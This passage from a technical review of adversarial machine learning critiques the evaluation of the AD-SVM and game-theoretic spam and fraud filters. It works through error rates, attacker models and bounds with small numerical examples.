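Some free-range results do not change with the strength of the attack. On the web pages, the accuracy is 0.606 at every strength for both C_f = 0.7 and C_f = 0.9. On the well-separated artificial data with C_f = 0.9, it is always 0.500. A filter that gives every item the same answer would produce these figures, and training returns such a filter when the anticipated attack is strong enough.

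The same thing may have happened in only some of the runs for other settings. With C_δ = 0.1 on the well-separated data, the average accuracy is 0.878 both without an attack and at strength 0.7. It seems unlikely that a single filter would misclassify 12% of such easy data and then make no more errors when the malicious items move most of the way to the innocuous ones. A simpler explanation is that about three quarters of the 100 runs produced a nearly perfect filter and the rest a useless one with an accuracy of 0.5. Results for individual runs would settle this, but Zhou and colleagues published only averages.

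### The false alarms behind the accuracy figures

Accuracy gives equal weight to malicious items that the filter misses and innocuous items that it blocks. But most users would rather delete a few spam messages than lose one important letter, so it matters which errors the AD-SVM makes. Zhou and colleagues report only accuracy, but their results at strength 1 let us estimate both kinds of error.

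At strength 1, every malicious test item is a copy of a randomly chosen innocuous one. The filter therefore blocks about the same share of both classes, and this share is its false alarm rate, α. If p is the share of malicious items in the test data, the accuracy is

(1 - p)(1 - α) + pα = (1 - p) - (1 - 2p)α

When the classes are equal in size, accuracy at strength 1 is 0.5 for every filter, which explains the 0.500s for the artificial data. In Spambase, 39.4% of the messages are spam, so accuracy at strength 1 is 0.606 - 0.212α, where α is the fraction of legitimate mail the filter blocks. The ordinary SVM's accuracy is 0.591, so it blocks about 7% of legitimate mail.

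The paper does not state p for the web pages, but the results determine it. The ordinary SVM has an accuracy of 0.428 at strength 1. If most pages were innocuous, an accuracy below 0.5 would mean that the SVM blocks more than half of the innocuous pages, which is impossible for a filter that gets 87% of the unaltered pages right. So most pages must be malicious. The constant accuracy of 0.606 then means that 60.6% of the pages are malicious and that the filters trained with C_f = 0.7 and 0.9 block every page.

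With α known, the remaining errors at each strength must be missed malicious items:

| Data | Classifier | Innocuous items blocked | Malicious items missed, no attack | Missed at strength 0.5 | Missed at strength 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | SVM | 7% | 19% | 50% | 69% |
| | AD-SVM, C_δ = 0.5 | 9% | 17% | 24% | 35% |
| | AD-SVM, C_δ = 0.1 | 4% | 35% | 34% | 40% |
| Web pages | SVM | 16% | 11% | 46% | 70% |
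| | AD-SVM, C_ξ = 0.5 | 28% | 6% | 19% | 41% |
| | AD-SVM, C_ξ = 0.9 | 40% | 4% | 16% | 29% |

These estimates are rough. On Spambase the false alarm rates could easily be off by a few points, since the ordinary SVM's rate comes out as 7% in one comparison and 9% in the other. The calculation also assumes that the filters in the different columns behave alike. That assumption fails for the free-range AD-SVM with C_f = 0.5 on the web pages, where the calculation gives a negative number of missed pages, probably because the columns come from different training runs. The rows in the table show no such contradiction.

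On Spambase, the AD-SVM with C_δ = 0.5 misses half as much altered spam as the ordinary SVM and blocks about as much legitimate mail. This is the best evidence in the paper that anticipating an attack can improve a filter. Lowering the ordinary SVM's threshold would also catch more altered spam, but it would block more legitimate mail.

On the web pages, the AD-SVM also misses far fewer altered pages, but the false alarm rate rises from 16% with the ordinary SVM to 28%, and to 40% with C_ξ = 0.9. Even 16% would be unacceptable in most applications. An ordinary SVM would also catch more spam pages if the defender lowered its threshold until it blocked 28% of the innocuous ones. Zhou and colleagues did not make this comparison, so it is unknown whether the AD-SVM would still be better.

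Anticipating a stronger attack also leads to opposite errors on the two datasets. On Spambase, the filter with C_δ = 0.1 misses about a third of the spam even when nobody has altered it, while in the web data the strongest setting blocks too many legitimate pages. This is likely because training favours the larger class when the anticipated attack leaves little difference between the two. The larger class is legitimate mail in Spambase and malicious pages in the web data.

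Preparing for an attack need not reduce accuracy on unaltered data. In *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a thesis that also uses the UCI spam data, some classifiers protected by a different method were more accurate under attack than the original classifiers were on unaltered data. The thesis suggests that anticipating an adversary regularises the classifier, keeping it from fitting accidental features of the training data. This would help most when there is little training data. Zhou and colleagues trained their Spambase filters on only about 230 messages, so some of the AD-SVM's advantage might disappear with a larger sample, but they did not vary the sample size to test this.

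### Choosing the constants

A defender who uses the AD-SVM has to decide how strong an attack to expect. Zhou and colleagues advise starting with the attacks that experts in the field consider plausible, and using cross-validation to find a value of C_f, C_δ or C_ξ that works well against them. They then advise gradually strengthening the anticipated attack, by raising C_f or C_ξ or lowering C_δ, and stopping just before performance deteriorates. Their rules of thumb are a C_δ of at most 0.5 or a C_ξ of at least 0.5 for the restrained model, and a C_f of at most 0.3 for the free-range model.

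Performance deteriorates at different points for different attacks. On the web pages, the best of the five tested values of C_ξ is 0.1 when there is no attack, 0.3 at strength 0.3, 0.7 at strength 0.5 and 0.9 at strength 0.7, so the defender still has to guess how strong the real attacks will be. The rules of thumb also allow C_f = 0.3, which lowered accuracy on the unattacked web pages by 11 points, and C_δ = 0.1, which let through a third of the unaltered spam in Spambase. Zhou and colleagues derived these rules from the same results that support the method, so the experiments do not show how well the rules would work on new data.

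It would be safer to consider the two kinds of error separately when choosing the constants. The defender first decides what share of innocuous items the filter may block. For each candidate value of the constant, he trains a filter and adjusts b until the filter meets this limit on held-out data. He then picks the value whose filter misses the fewest malicious items over the range of attacks he considers plausible. He needs separate data sets for training, choosing the constant and the final test, because a filter chosen for its results on one set will look better on that set than it really is.

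### An attacker who responds to the defence

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the attacker makes the same kind of change whichever filter he faces, without looking at its weights. A real spammer who finds that his usual changes no longer work will try others.

For example, of the two small filters compared earlier, the ordinary SVM has weights (0.64, 0.48), and the AD-SVM, trained on the assumption that the spammer keeps his links, has weights (0.4, 1.2). After the anticipated attack, the spam message (3, 2) scores 0.04 with the ordinary SVM and 1.00 with the AD-SVM, so the AD-SVM appears much safer in a test with this attack.

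An attacker who knows the weights would tailor his changes to each filter. If he cannot remove links, the AD-SVM is better than the test suggests. He would have to lower the vocabulary by 4 units to evade it, and the message has only 3, while 1.56 units are enough for the ordinary SVM. But if he can remove links, he needs to remove only 1.33 of them to evade the AD-SVM. If a one-unit change to either feature is equally hard for him, the AD-SVM is then easier to evade than the ordinary SVM. The test with a fixed attack cannot reveal this weakness, because the training assumed that he cannot remove links.

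A sound test therefore requires a new attack against every filter being compared, including the defended ones. This takes little computation for linear filters, because formulas give the best attack directly. The test should also include attacks that the training ruled out. For the web page filters, where C_δ was 1, an obvious choice is an attacker who inserts byte values that the page did not already contain. Another is an attacker whose total change is limited but who can apply all of it to one feature.

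Biggio and colleagues describe a general procedure for such tests. The tester first states the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows, which may include the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned weights and the filter's answers to queries. The tester also specifies which items and features the attacker can change, and by how much. The tester then works out the best attack under these assumptions, applies it and measures the damage, and repeats the test for attackers with more or less knowledge and ability.

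They warn against relying on the attacker's ignorance. A filter that is safe only while its workings are secret can fail suddenly when they leak, so the test should normally assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm. Assuming that he also knows the weights gives a worst case, which may be too pessimistic.

### Plotting errors against the strength of the attack

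Such a test produces a curve that plots the share of malicious items the filter misses against how much the attacker may change. The curve starts at the ordinary miss rate, where the attacker can change nothing, and rises as the attacker is allowed to change more. Biggio and colleagues consider a classifier more secure if its curve rises more gradually.

For a linear filter and an attacker limited by straight-line distance, the tester can draw the curve without simulating any attacks. An item with a positive score can evade the filter only if its distance from the hyperplane, f(x)/‖w‖, is less than the attacker's limit. At each distance, the curve gives the share of malicious test items that are within that distance of the hyperplane or already on the wrong side. If three spam messages score 5, 2 and 0.5 under the weights (2, 1), their distances are 2.24, 0.89 and 0.22, so an attacker who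 can move each message by 1 can evade the filter with two of them. If the attacker's limit is on the sum of absolute changes, the tester divides the scores by the largest absolute weight instead, provided that the feature with that weight can change enough.

The attacker does not alter innocuous items, so a given filter's false alarm rate is the same at every attack strength and appears as a horizontal line on the same plot. But if the defender retrains the filter for each attack strength he expects, the false alarm rate changes too, and on the web pages it would have risen steeply. Two filters can be meaningfully compared only if their false alarm rates are equal or the tester shows both rates.

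Biggio and colleagues set every classifier in their PDF test to the same false alarm rate of 0.5% and plotted missed malware against the number of added keywords. An SVM with a curved boundary was harder to evade than the linear one.

A false alarm rate of 0.5% is difficult to measure with so few files. The experiments used 500 legitimate files, with about 250 in each test set, and 0.5% of 250 is little more than one file. The threshold therefore depends on one or two unusual files, although averaging over five random splits reduces the problem. As a rough guide, if a filter raises no false alarms on n legitimate items, its true false alarm rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. To show this way that the rate is below 0.5%, a tester would need about 600 legitimate items with no false alarms.

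Curves can show differences between classifiers that ordinary tests miss. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes a test for a designer choosing between a linear SVM and logistic regression, another way of training a linear classifier. The attacker may change a limited number of words in each spam message, by disguising bad words or inserting good ones, and picks the words that lower the score most. The tester then repeats the attack with a higher limit.

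The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports a 2014 comparison of this kind, in which the attacker added the most effective good words. The two classifiers were equally accurate on unaltered mail, but logistic regression was more robust against the attack. According to the survey, spammers rarely know a filter as well as this attacker did.

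*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) found the same pattern on 75,419 emails from 2007, using a thousand features that each record whether a particular word occurs. All the classifiers performed about equally well without an attack, but declined at different rates under attack. The ones that declined least had more even weights, so the attacker had to change more words to lower the score by the same amount.

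In these tests the attacker changes the list of features, not the email. This is reasonable when each feature only records whether a word occurs, because a spammer can write a message with almost any combination of words. It is less reasonable for the attack of Zhou and colleagues, because averaging the features of two web pages may not give the features of any working page. Their results may therefore overstate or understate what a real attacker could do.

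### Comparisons with other methods

Few of the later results show much about how the AD-SVM compares with other defences. In the same year, three of its four inventors, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham, proposed another defence in *Sparse Bayesian Adversarial Learning Using Relevance Vector Machine Ensembles*. This defence combines several classifiers of a different type, each trained while a simulated attacker shifts the malicious data. They tested it on Spambase and the web pages with almost the same attack as before, plus some random noise. They cite the AD-SVM but do not include it in the comparison.

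The AD-SVM's earlier results cannot fill the gap either, because the ranking of the methods changes too much with the set-up to be a good basis for choosing a defence. In the new tests, the ordinary SVM misclassified 37.5% of the Spambase messages at strength 0.3, twice the 18.8% in the AD-SVM experiments. The new classifiers were trained on half as many messages, which may account for some of the difference. The one-class SVM, which had done badly before, was now the best of the four methods on Spambase up to strength 0.5.

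In *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, Wu, Hu and Gu (2021) include a baseline, "adv-linear-SVM", that they attribute to the 2012 paper, but their formula describes a different method. Their attacker may move every instance, including innocuous ones, by a fixed straight-line distance in any direction. The attacker has no target instance, and the formula doesn't use the relative gap. Training against this attacker amounts to an extra penalty on the length of w, so the baseline's performance is weak evidence about the restrained AD-SVM.

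Their attacks are better suited to testing a defence because they all respond to the defended classifier. The attacks are standard methods from research on neural networks. Most compute each change from the gradient of the classifier under test, and one needs only the confidence of the classifier's predictions. Training an AD-SVM on the restrained model and testing it with such attacks, at a fixed false alarm rate, would give a more informative baseline than either paper provides.

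### What the training data can guarantee

All these tests need data that the defender has not used for training, and they cover only the items in the test set. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) show how to use the training data alone to bound the risk from an attack. They work mainly with support vector regression, a relative of the SVM that predicts a number instead of a class. Its prediction is a band of fixed width around a linear function, and is wrong if the true value lies outside the band.

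The user specifies a region around each possible data point that contains every altered version an adversary might produce. The adversarial risk is the probability that a new point's region does not fit entirely inside the band, in which case the adversary could cause an error. Training can use just a few altered versions of each point, because the bounds still cover the whole region.

To find the bounds, the user counts the training points that meet at least one of these conditions:

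1. Some point in the region around the training point lies outside the band.
2. One of the altered versions used in training lies exactly on the edge of the band.
3. One of the altered versions used in training lies outside the band.

The first condition measures how often the adversary succeeds on the training data. This alone would be too optimistic, because the band was fitted to the same data. Counting the points on the edge corrects for the fit, because those points determined where the band lies. The third condition contributes only if training allowed for changes outside the region, in which case the theory gives an upper bound but no lower bound.

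If the count is s and there are N training points, the risk is roughly s/N. Campi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the risk, and both approach s/N as N grows. For any data distribution, the bounds hold with probability at least 1 - β, where the user chooses β. A very small β widens the bounds only slightly, since they depend only on its logarithm.

One of their examples uses flight data from a small remotely piloted aircraft, with 1,350 training points and β = 0.0001. A band trained without regard to an adversary had a count of 108, which puts its adversarial risk between 4.8% and 12.0%. A band trained on altered points was 18% wider, but its count was 14, which puts its risk between 0.2% and 2.9%.

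Data from four further flights gave estimates of 7.6% and 1.4%, both within the bounds. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Campi and colleagues got these estimates by multiplying the measured error rates, 1.9% and 0.3%, by four to allow for an adversary who could pick the worst of several alterations. They hope the errors in this approximation roughly cancel out.

The user can also keep the trained band, enlarge the regions step by step and recalculate the bounds each time. This gives a curve of risk against attack strength, similar to the one Biggio and colleagues obtain from test data, but with a guarantee.

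For an AD-SVM, the count would include each malicious training instance that the attacker can move to or past the edge of the margin, and each innocuous instance that lies on or past it. This is easy to check for a linear filter, because a formula gives the lowest score the attacker can reach. The bound would be somewhat cautious, because it would count instances that only end up inside the margin as well as real errors.

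The theory does not yet extend to this case. It requires that, for every possible classifier, the probability of an instance lying exactly on the edge of the margin is zero. This holds for regression if the predicted quantity varies continuously, but it can fail for classification. A filter with w = 0 and b = 1 gives every message a score of exactly 1, which puts every malicious message on the edge. Features that count words cause a similar problem, since many messages can have exactly the same score. Campi and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is harder to meet for SVM classifiers and expect that a workaround from earlier work without an adversary will also work here, but they leave this for later.

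The guarantee would also require the training data to be independent samples from the same source as the future data, before any attack. The region around each instance must depend only on that instance, which rules out a target computed from the training data, such as their centroid. A defender could avoid this problem by computing the centroid from separate mail. If he tries several values of C_δ and keeps the best, he has to multiply β by the number of values, which again weakens the guarantee only slightly.

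To cover data whose source changes after training, Campi and colleagues add the term μ/R to the upper bound. R is the radius of the regions, and μ limits how far the future distribution is from the old one, measured by the average distance data would have to move to turn one into the other. In an example with 500 points, the bound was 20.9%, while the two shifts they constructed to do as much damage as possible led to risks of 7.2% and 11.8%. But the user has to know μ, and cannot learn from the training data how much spam will change next year.

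The defender also cannot tell from the training data whether real attackers will stay within the regions. If he wrongly assumes that spammers cannot remove links, the bound applies only to the attack he described, not to the one he faces. Like the accuracy figures of Zhou and colleagues, the bound also does not separate the two kinds of error. With a risk of at most 3%, the filter could be blocking up to 3% of all mail by mistake, or every error could be a spam message that got through.

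## Attackers with goals and costs of their own

The AD-SVM and other worst-case defences assume that the attacker wants whatever raises the defender's loss most. In game theory this is a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, object that real attackers have other goals. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while the email provider wants to catch nearly all spam with almost no false alarms. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites, and a defender who assumes they are may be too pessimistic about what attackers will do.

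Their model therefore gives the attacker a loss function of his own and makes him pay for each change.

### The defender commits first

The model is a Stackelberg game in which the defender moves first and the attacker replies after seeing the move. This order fits spam filtering because spammers can probe a filter that is already running. If both sides had to choose at the same time, the natural solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Brückner and Scheffer, who had studied that game earlier, warn that its solution can fail badly for the defender if there are several equilibria, if the attacker does not play his equilibrium strategy, or if he has already looked at the filter.

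Once w and b are fixed, the attacker chooses for each message the displacement δ that minimises

ℓ(f(x + δ)) + λ‖δ‖²

The function ℓ is the attacker's loss. It rises with the score, because a high score means that the filter blocks the message. The constant λ is the price of change. The defender wants the weights that do best once the attacker has replied:

minimise Σ_i L(f(x_i + δ_i), y_i) + (ρ/2)‖w‖² over w and b

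subject to: each δ_i minimises ℓ(f(x_i + δ_i)) + λ‖δ_i‖²

Here L is the defender's loss and ρ sets the penalty on long weight vectors. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Such problems are NP-hard even when their objectives and constraints are all linear, so no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time.

The quadratic price makes this case easier. If ℓ is convex, adding λ‖δ‖² gives a bowl-shaped function with exactly one lowest point, so the attacker has exactly one best reply. At the lowest point the gradient is zero:

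ℓ'(f(x + δ))w + 2λδ = 0

The displacement must therefore be a multiple of w. Writing it as δ = τw turns the condition into an equation for a single number:

τ = -ℓ'(f(x) + τ‖w‖²)/(2λ)

The defender can drop the inner problem and add this equation as a constraint, with one unknown τ_i for each training message. This leaves a single problem that standard software can handle. Unlike the AD-SVM problem, it is generally not convex, so the software may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

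The derivation also assumes that the attacker can reach every point in the feature space. With a linear loss and λ = 0.25, the best reply to the example filter moves the message (3, 2) by (-4, -2), which leaves it with -1 units of sales vocabulary, which no real message can have. Brückner and Scheffer started with features that record whether each word occurs, then trained on a transformed version of those features, in which a point need not correspond to any possible email.

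### Limits, prices and pay-offs

In the simplest case, the attacker's loss is the score. The attacker then applies the same displacement, δ = -w/(2λ), to every message, which lowers every score by ‖w‖²/(2λ). For the example filter with w = (2, 1) and λ = 1, the displacement is (-1, -0.5) and each score drops by 2.5 points.

In Brückner and Scheffer's model, a single player represents all senders, because people who write legitimate mail also want it delivered. The scores of legitimate messages therefore fall by the same amount as those of spam. A filter with a free constant b could cancel this attack by adding ‖w‖²/(2λ) to b, and training would return the weights of an ordinary SVM. Their filter has no separate constant, so its weights change. They show that this filter is equivalent to the SVM with uneven margins, a known variant that requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate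 mail.

If only spammers move, the attack affects training even with a free constant. For the spam message (3, 2) and the legitimate message (1, 0.5), with λ = 1 and C = 1, the weights become (0.8, 0.6) instead of the ordinary SVM's (0.64, 0.48). The boundary keeps its orientation but moves closer to the legitimate message, from a distance of 1.25 to 1. The AD-SVM turned the boundary because the spammer could not remove links, and a model that applies the same penalty to changes in every feature cannot represent that difference between features.

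With the score as the loss, doubling w and b doubles the displacement, even though it changes none of the filter's decisions. A spammer would hardly change his message more just because the provider had doubled its weights. At λ = 1 the example message ends with a score of 2.5, well short of the boundary, but under the doubled filter it lands exactly on the boundary.

Brückner and Scheffer also consider a logistic loss for the attacker, log(1 + e^f), which flattens out as the score f becomes more negative. An attacker with this loss gains little from lowering the score further once a message is safely past the filter.

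A third kind of attacker, like the spammer modelled by Dalvi and colleagues, earns a fixed gain if the message passes and nothing otherwise. Suppose that passing is worth 1 and each unit of straight-line distance costs 0.4. Crossing the boundary is then profitable only for messages less than 2.5 away from it. The example message is 2.24 away, so the spammer disguises it at a cost of 0.89 and keeps a profit of 0.11. A message with a score of 6 is 2.68 away, and disguising it would cost 1.07, so the spammer leaves it unchanged.

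The table compares the attackers on four spam messages under the example filter, ignoring the limits of the feature ranges.

| Attacker | Score 6 becomes | Score 5 becomes | Score 1 becomes | Score -1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit: distance up to 2.5, no cost | 0.41 | -0.59 | -4.59 | -6.59 |
| Price, linear loss, λ = 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | -1.5 | -3.5 |
| Price, logistic loss, λ = 1 | 3.57 | 2.66 | -0.15 | -1.47 |
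| Gain 1, cost 0.4 per unit of distance | 6 | just below 0 | just below 0 | -1 |

The two attackers with quadratic costs both alter messages that the filter still blocks. The logistic attacker makes his largest changes to the message with the highest score, which is the least likely to get through. An attacker seeking profit would give up on that message. His gain would jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary, but such a gain is not convex, and the proof of a unique reply needs a convex loss. Brückner and Scheffer's attacker is more realistic than a purely hostile one because he has his own aims, but those aims are partly chosen to make the problem solvable.

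The same messages get through in the first and last rows, apart from those at exactly 2.5, because a gain of 1 covers a move of at most 2.5 units at a cost of 0.4 per unit. A defender who only counts missed messages can therefore treat the two attackers alike. Training with the hinge loss requires distinguishing them, since the limited attacker pushes messages far past the boundary and causes a larger loss.

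### Tests on later email

Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on four collections of real email, each with 75,496 to 169,612 messages. They trained each filter 20 times, on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest, and tested it on the later mail in chronological order. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags.

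They divided the later mail in each collection into 20 blocks and checked each block for a statistically significant difference between every two methods. That gives 80 comparisons per pair. The filter trained against the logistic attacker did as follows:

| Compared with | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Filter trained against a worst-case attacker who pays the same kind of price | 48 | 9 |
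| SVM trained against the worst rescaling of features | 30 | 18 |
| Filter trained against the linear attacker | 23 | 10 |
| Filter from the game with simultaneous moves | 16 | 14 |

The third row is the most direct evidence for their objection, because the two filters differ mainly in the attacker's goal. Some of the gap may come from the computation, however, since the worst-case version does not meet the conditions of their theorem and has to be solved by a different method. The results in the last row are nearly equal, so the order of moves mattered little here.

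In a separate run, simulated senders facing the lowest penalty for changing words added an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for legitimate messages. When the penalty was 16 times higher, they no longer changed legitimate messages, but still added 7.1 words to spam and deleted 8.7. Legitimate messages changed less because the logistic loss gives a sender little to gain when his message already has a low score. The model includes no separate assumption that legitimate senders rarely try to evade filters.

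These experiments use real changes in email over several years, which makes them more realistic in one respect than a simulated attack, but the spammers were not reacting to these filters. Brückner and Scheffer also set the penalty for changing a message by cross-validation on the training messages, so it reflects what worked on old mail and not what a change costs a spammer. As with the AD-SVM on Spambase, part of the advantage may come from better protection against overfitting. The lead over the ordinary methods shrank as the training set grew, and most methods did about equally well on a collection covering only about three months. Both findings fit this explanation, but the second would also be expected if the filters had learned to anticipate spammers, because spam had little time to change.

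### When several replies are equally good

The profit-seeking spammer is indifferent between disguising a message exactly 2.5 from the boundary and leaving it alone, because getting it past the filter earns him 1 and costs him 1. Under the optimistic assumption, he breaks such ties in the defender's favour and the filter blocks the message. Under the pessimistic assumption, he sends the disguised version, so the defender has to keep the message slightly more than 2.5 from the boundary.

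Ties can matter more than this. Two versions of a message might get through at the same cost to the spammer, while only one carries a link to malware. For attacks on a finished classifier, the pessimistic assumption is usually more sensible, since there is no reason to expect a spammer to choose the less harmful version. Brückner and Scheffer's problem is pessimistic in form, but their attacker has only one best reply, so there are no ties to break.

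Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, drop the assumptions of convexity and uniqueness. Their attacker does not alter existing messages one by one. He controls a generator that produces new ones, and its output for word j is

(tanh(α_j(v - β_j)) + 1)/2

where v is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once before training. The function tanh rises smoothly from -1 to 1. When α_j is large, the output is close to 0 if v is below β_j and close to 1 if v is above it. The parameter β_j is therefore roughly the share of generated messages without the word. This gives the attacker smooth parameters to adjust even though real messages either contain a word or do not.

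The defender trains a linear classifier with the logistic loss on real and generated messages together. The attacker's loss is the same function with the labels swapped, so he wants the filter to classify his spam as legitimate. His loss includes no penalty for changing messages.

Without convexity, a zero gradient no longer guarantees a best reply. Benfield and colleagues instead require that the attacker's loss be no greater than the lowest value he could achieve against the current filter. From this they derive conditions that a locally optimal filter must satisfy, given some technical assumptions, and write them as a system of equations:

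1. The gradient of the defender's loss with respect to the weights is zero.
2. The gradient of the defender's loss with respect to the generator's parameters is a non-negative multiple of the attacker's.
3. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the generator's parameters is zero.

With 1,000 words there are 5,000 equations and 3,001 unknowns. The Levenberg-Marquardt method, a standard algorithm for such systems, searches for values that minimise the sum of squared errors. A solution satisfies the necessary conditions for an optimum but may not be an optimum.

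Their argument for dropping uniqueness is weaker than it looks. They prove that two different settings of the generator can be equally good for the attacker, but the two settings in the proof produce exactly the same message, so the defender's loss is the same whichever one the attacker picks.

The lack of a penalty causes a more serious problem. The attacker does best to leave out every word the filter gives a positive weight and include every word it gives a negative weight, so his ideal spam is a list of all the innocent words. Because tanh never reaches -1 or 1, he can approach this list but not produce it, so strictly speaking he has no best reply.

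In practice the algorithm stops long before that, and Benfield and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to the starting value of β. This is probably because the generator is steep. They start with α_j = 1,000, where a small change in β_j leaves most generated values unchanged, so the second and third sets of equations already nearly hold. The most consistent results came from starting with the word frequencies in a random sample of real messages. The starting point thus seems to keep the generated spam close to real mail, as a penalty for moving away from it would.

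### Spam and fake reviews over the years

Benfield and colleagues tested the model on 68,338 emails and on about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories. In each case they trained on the 2,000 oldest items and tested on the rest year by year. They replaced the F-measure with a score called P4, which also falls when the filter handles legitimate items badly. If 90 of 100 messages are spam, a filter that blocks everything has an F-measure of 0.95 but a P4 of 0.

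They report the comparison with Brückner and Scheffer's model in plots, year by year:

| Data | Years | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Email | From 2003 | Better in every year for at least one amount of generated spam |
| Reviews | 2004 to 2006 | Worse for every amount of generated reviews |
| Reviews | From 2007 | As good or better in every year for at least one amount |
| Reviews | 2012 to 2014 | Better for every amount |

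On email up to 2001, the new model was generally no better than ordinary logistic regression and often worse. Benfield and colleagues expected this, since the generated spam is meant to resemble later mail and so makes the training data less representative of early mail.

"At least one amount" is a generous criterion, because a defender would have to choose among the seven amounts tested, from 5% to 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set, without seeing future data. The smallest amounts did best fairly consistently, so a defender who started with 5% or 7.5% might have kept much of the benefit. The sensitivity to the starting point is a harder problem, because the training data do not show which starting point will work well on mail from several years later. The results for reviews from 2012 to 2014 are the strongest, because they do not depend on picking the right amount.

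*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) extends the approach to predicting numbers. In its example, a homeowner understates the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. The attacker has a target value for the prediction, and a limit on the cosine similarity between the true and altered features keeps the lies plausible. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the two lists of features, not their size. In the running example, the spammer could therefore change (3, 2) to (0.3, 0.2), which has a similarity of 1 to the original and a score of -2.2.

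They tested the method on 4,898 wines and 414 houses, with simulated attacks on part of the test data. Its error was lowest when the attacker modelled in training controlled only one wine or two houses. When that attacker controlled more, the error rose to about that of ordinary regression. A single wine can have so much influence because the training objective averages the attacker's items separately from the rest, so one altered wine counts as much as all the unaltered ones together.

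### A game on the two error rates

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, Farokhi (2019) works directly with the two kinds of error instead of the hinge loss. The defender wants to catch as many malicious items as possible while blocking no more than a set share of innocuous ones. The attacker wants to get as many malicious items through as possible, but the average squared distance by which it can change them is limited.

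Farokhi assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution and that the attacker applies the same linear transformation to every malicious item, possibly with added noise. The scores of each class are then Gaussian too, and the miss rate depends only on how many standard deviations the average malicious score lies above zero. The filter misses 2.3% of malicious items if the average is two standard deviations above zero, and 31% if the attacker reduces this to half a standard deviation. Each side can find its best response to the other by solving a convex problem. The algorithm repeatedly computes both best responses and moves each side part of the way toward its own, in shrinking steps.

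He applied this to data on 70,000 people with and without heart disease, imagining somebody who falsifies medical records to pass a life insurance test. The classifier was supposed to flag at most 10% of healthy people.

| Situation | Healthy people flagged | People with heart disease missed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Attack on an unprepared classifier | 10.1% | 97.6% |
| Both sides at the equilibrium | 8.7% | 63.0% |

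The prepared classifier catches many more of the altered records without raising more false alarms. It still misses nearly two thirds of them, and Farokhi notes that catching more would mean flagging more healthy people.

Farokhi gives each side its own objective, but the two sides' interests are directly opposed because the miss rate and the detection rate always add up to 1. His game is therefore another worst-case model, though it accounts for false alarms better than the AD-SVM does. His classifier is an SVM only in the form of its decision rule, because he derives the weights from the fitted Gaussian distributions, not from a margin.

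### A threshold drawn at random

A defender who commits to one filter shows the attacker exactly what he can do without being detected. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio study a defender who chooses the rule at random. An unknown user is an attacker with probability p and a normal user otherwise. The attacker picks a pattern of behaviour that earns him a reward. If the defender detects him, he keeps the reward but loses a fixed amount c_d. The defender loses what the attacker gains, plus c_fa for each false alarm. Both sides choose at the same time.

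They allow the classifier to take any form, but the defender loses nothing by using only one simple kind of rule, which flags any behaviour that would earn an attacker more than some threshold. In most cases the defender should choose the threshold at random, because the attacker would stay just below a fixed one.

The defender can choose the probabilities of the thresholds so that the attacker is indifferent between the attacks within their range. Suppose that an intruder earns 1 for each file he copies and loses 10 if detected. The defender spreads the thresholds so that each further file raises the chance of detection by 0.1. By copying one more file, the intruder then earns 1 and loses 0.1·10 = 1 on average. In general, within the range of thresholds the defender uses, the probability of each threshold is the increase in the attacker's reward since the previous threshold, divided by c_d,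 his loss if detected.

The attacker, for his part, imitates normal users, but only in the more rewarding kinds of behaviour. There he chooses each behaviour in proportion to how often normal users show it, multiplied by

((1 - p)/p)·(c_fa/c_d)

At this rate, the defender's expected gain from flagging the behaviour equals the expected loss from false alarms. In the example, 20% of users are attackers, detection costs 120 and a false alarm costs 140, so attackers show each of these behaviours 4.67 times as often as normal users.

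When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the defence becomes a linear classifier with fixed weights and a random threshold. The weights come from the attacker's reward, whereas an SVM learns its weights from the difference between the classes in the training data. The defence still works if the attacker knows how likely each threshold is, as long as he cannot find out the chosen threshold before he acts.

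Dritsoula and colleagues assume that an attacker gains from an attack even if it is detected. They point out that this does not fit ordinary spam, because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. It fits fake news and malicious apps better, because they do their damage before anyone detects them. Under this assumption, both sides' best strategies are the same as in a certain zero-sum game, so they are easy to compute and guarantee the defender a minimum pay-off whatever the attacker does.

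### When each item prefers its own class

The models so far assume that everyone who alters an item wants the same class, which is not always true. When US health authorities set simple rules for who could get a COVID-19 test early in the pandemic, people who could work from home often wanted to qualify, while some low-paid workers without paid leave preferred not to, for fear of losing their income. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) gives each item a number r for how much it prefers the label +1 to -1, with r negative if it prefers -1. An item at x moves to the point z that maximises its gain minus the cost of moving, where the gain is r if the classifier labels z as +1 and 0 otherwise. Moving does not change the item's true label.

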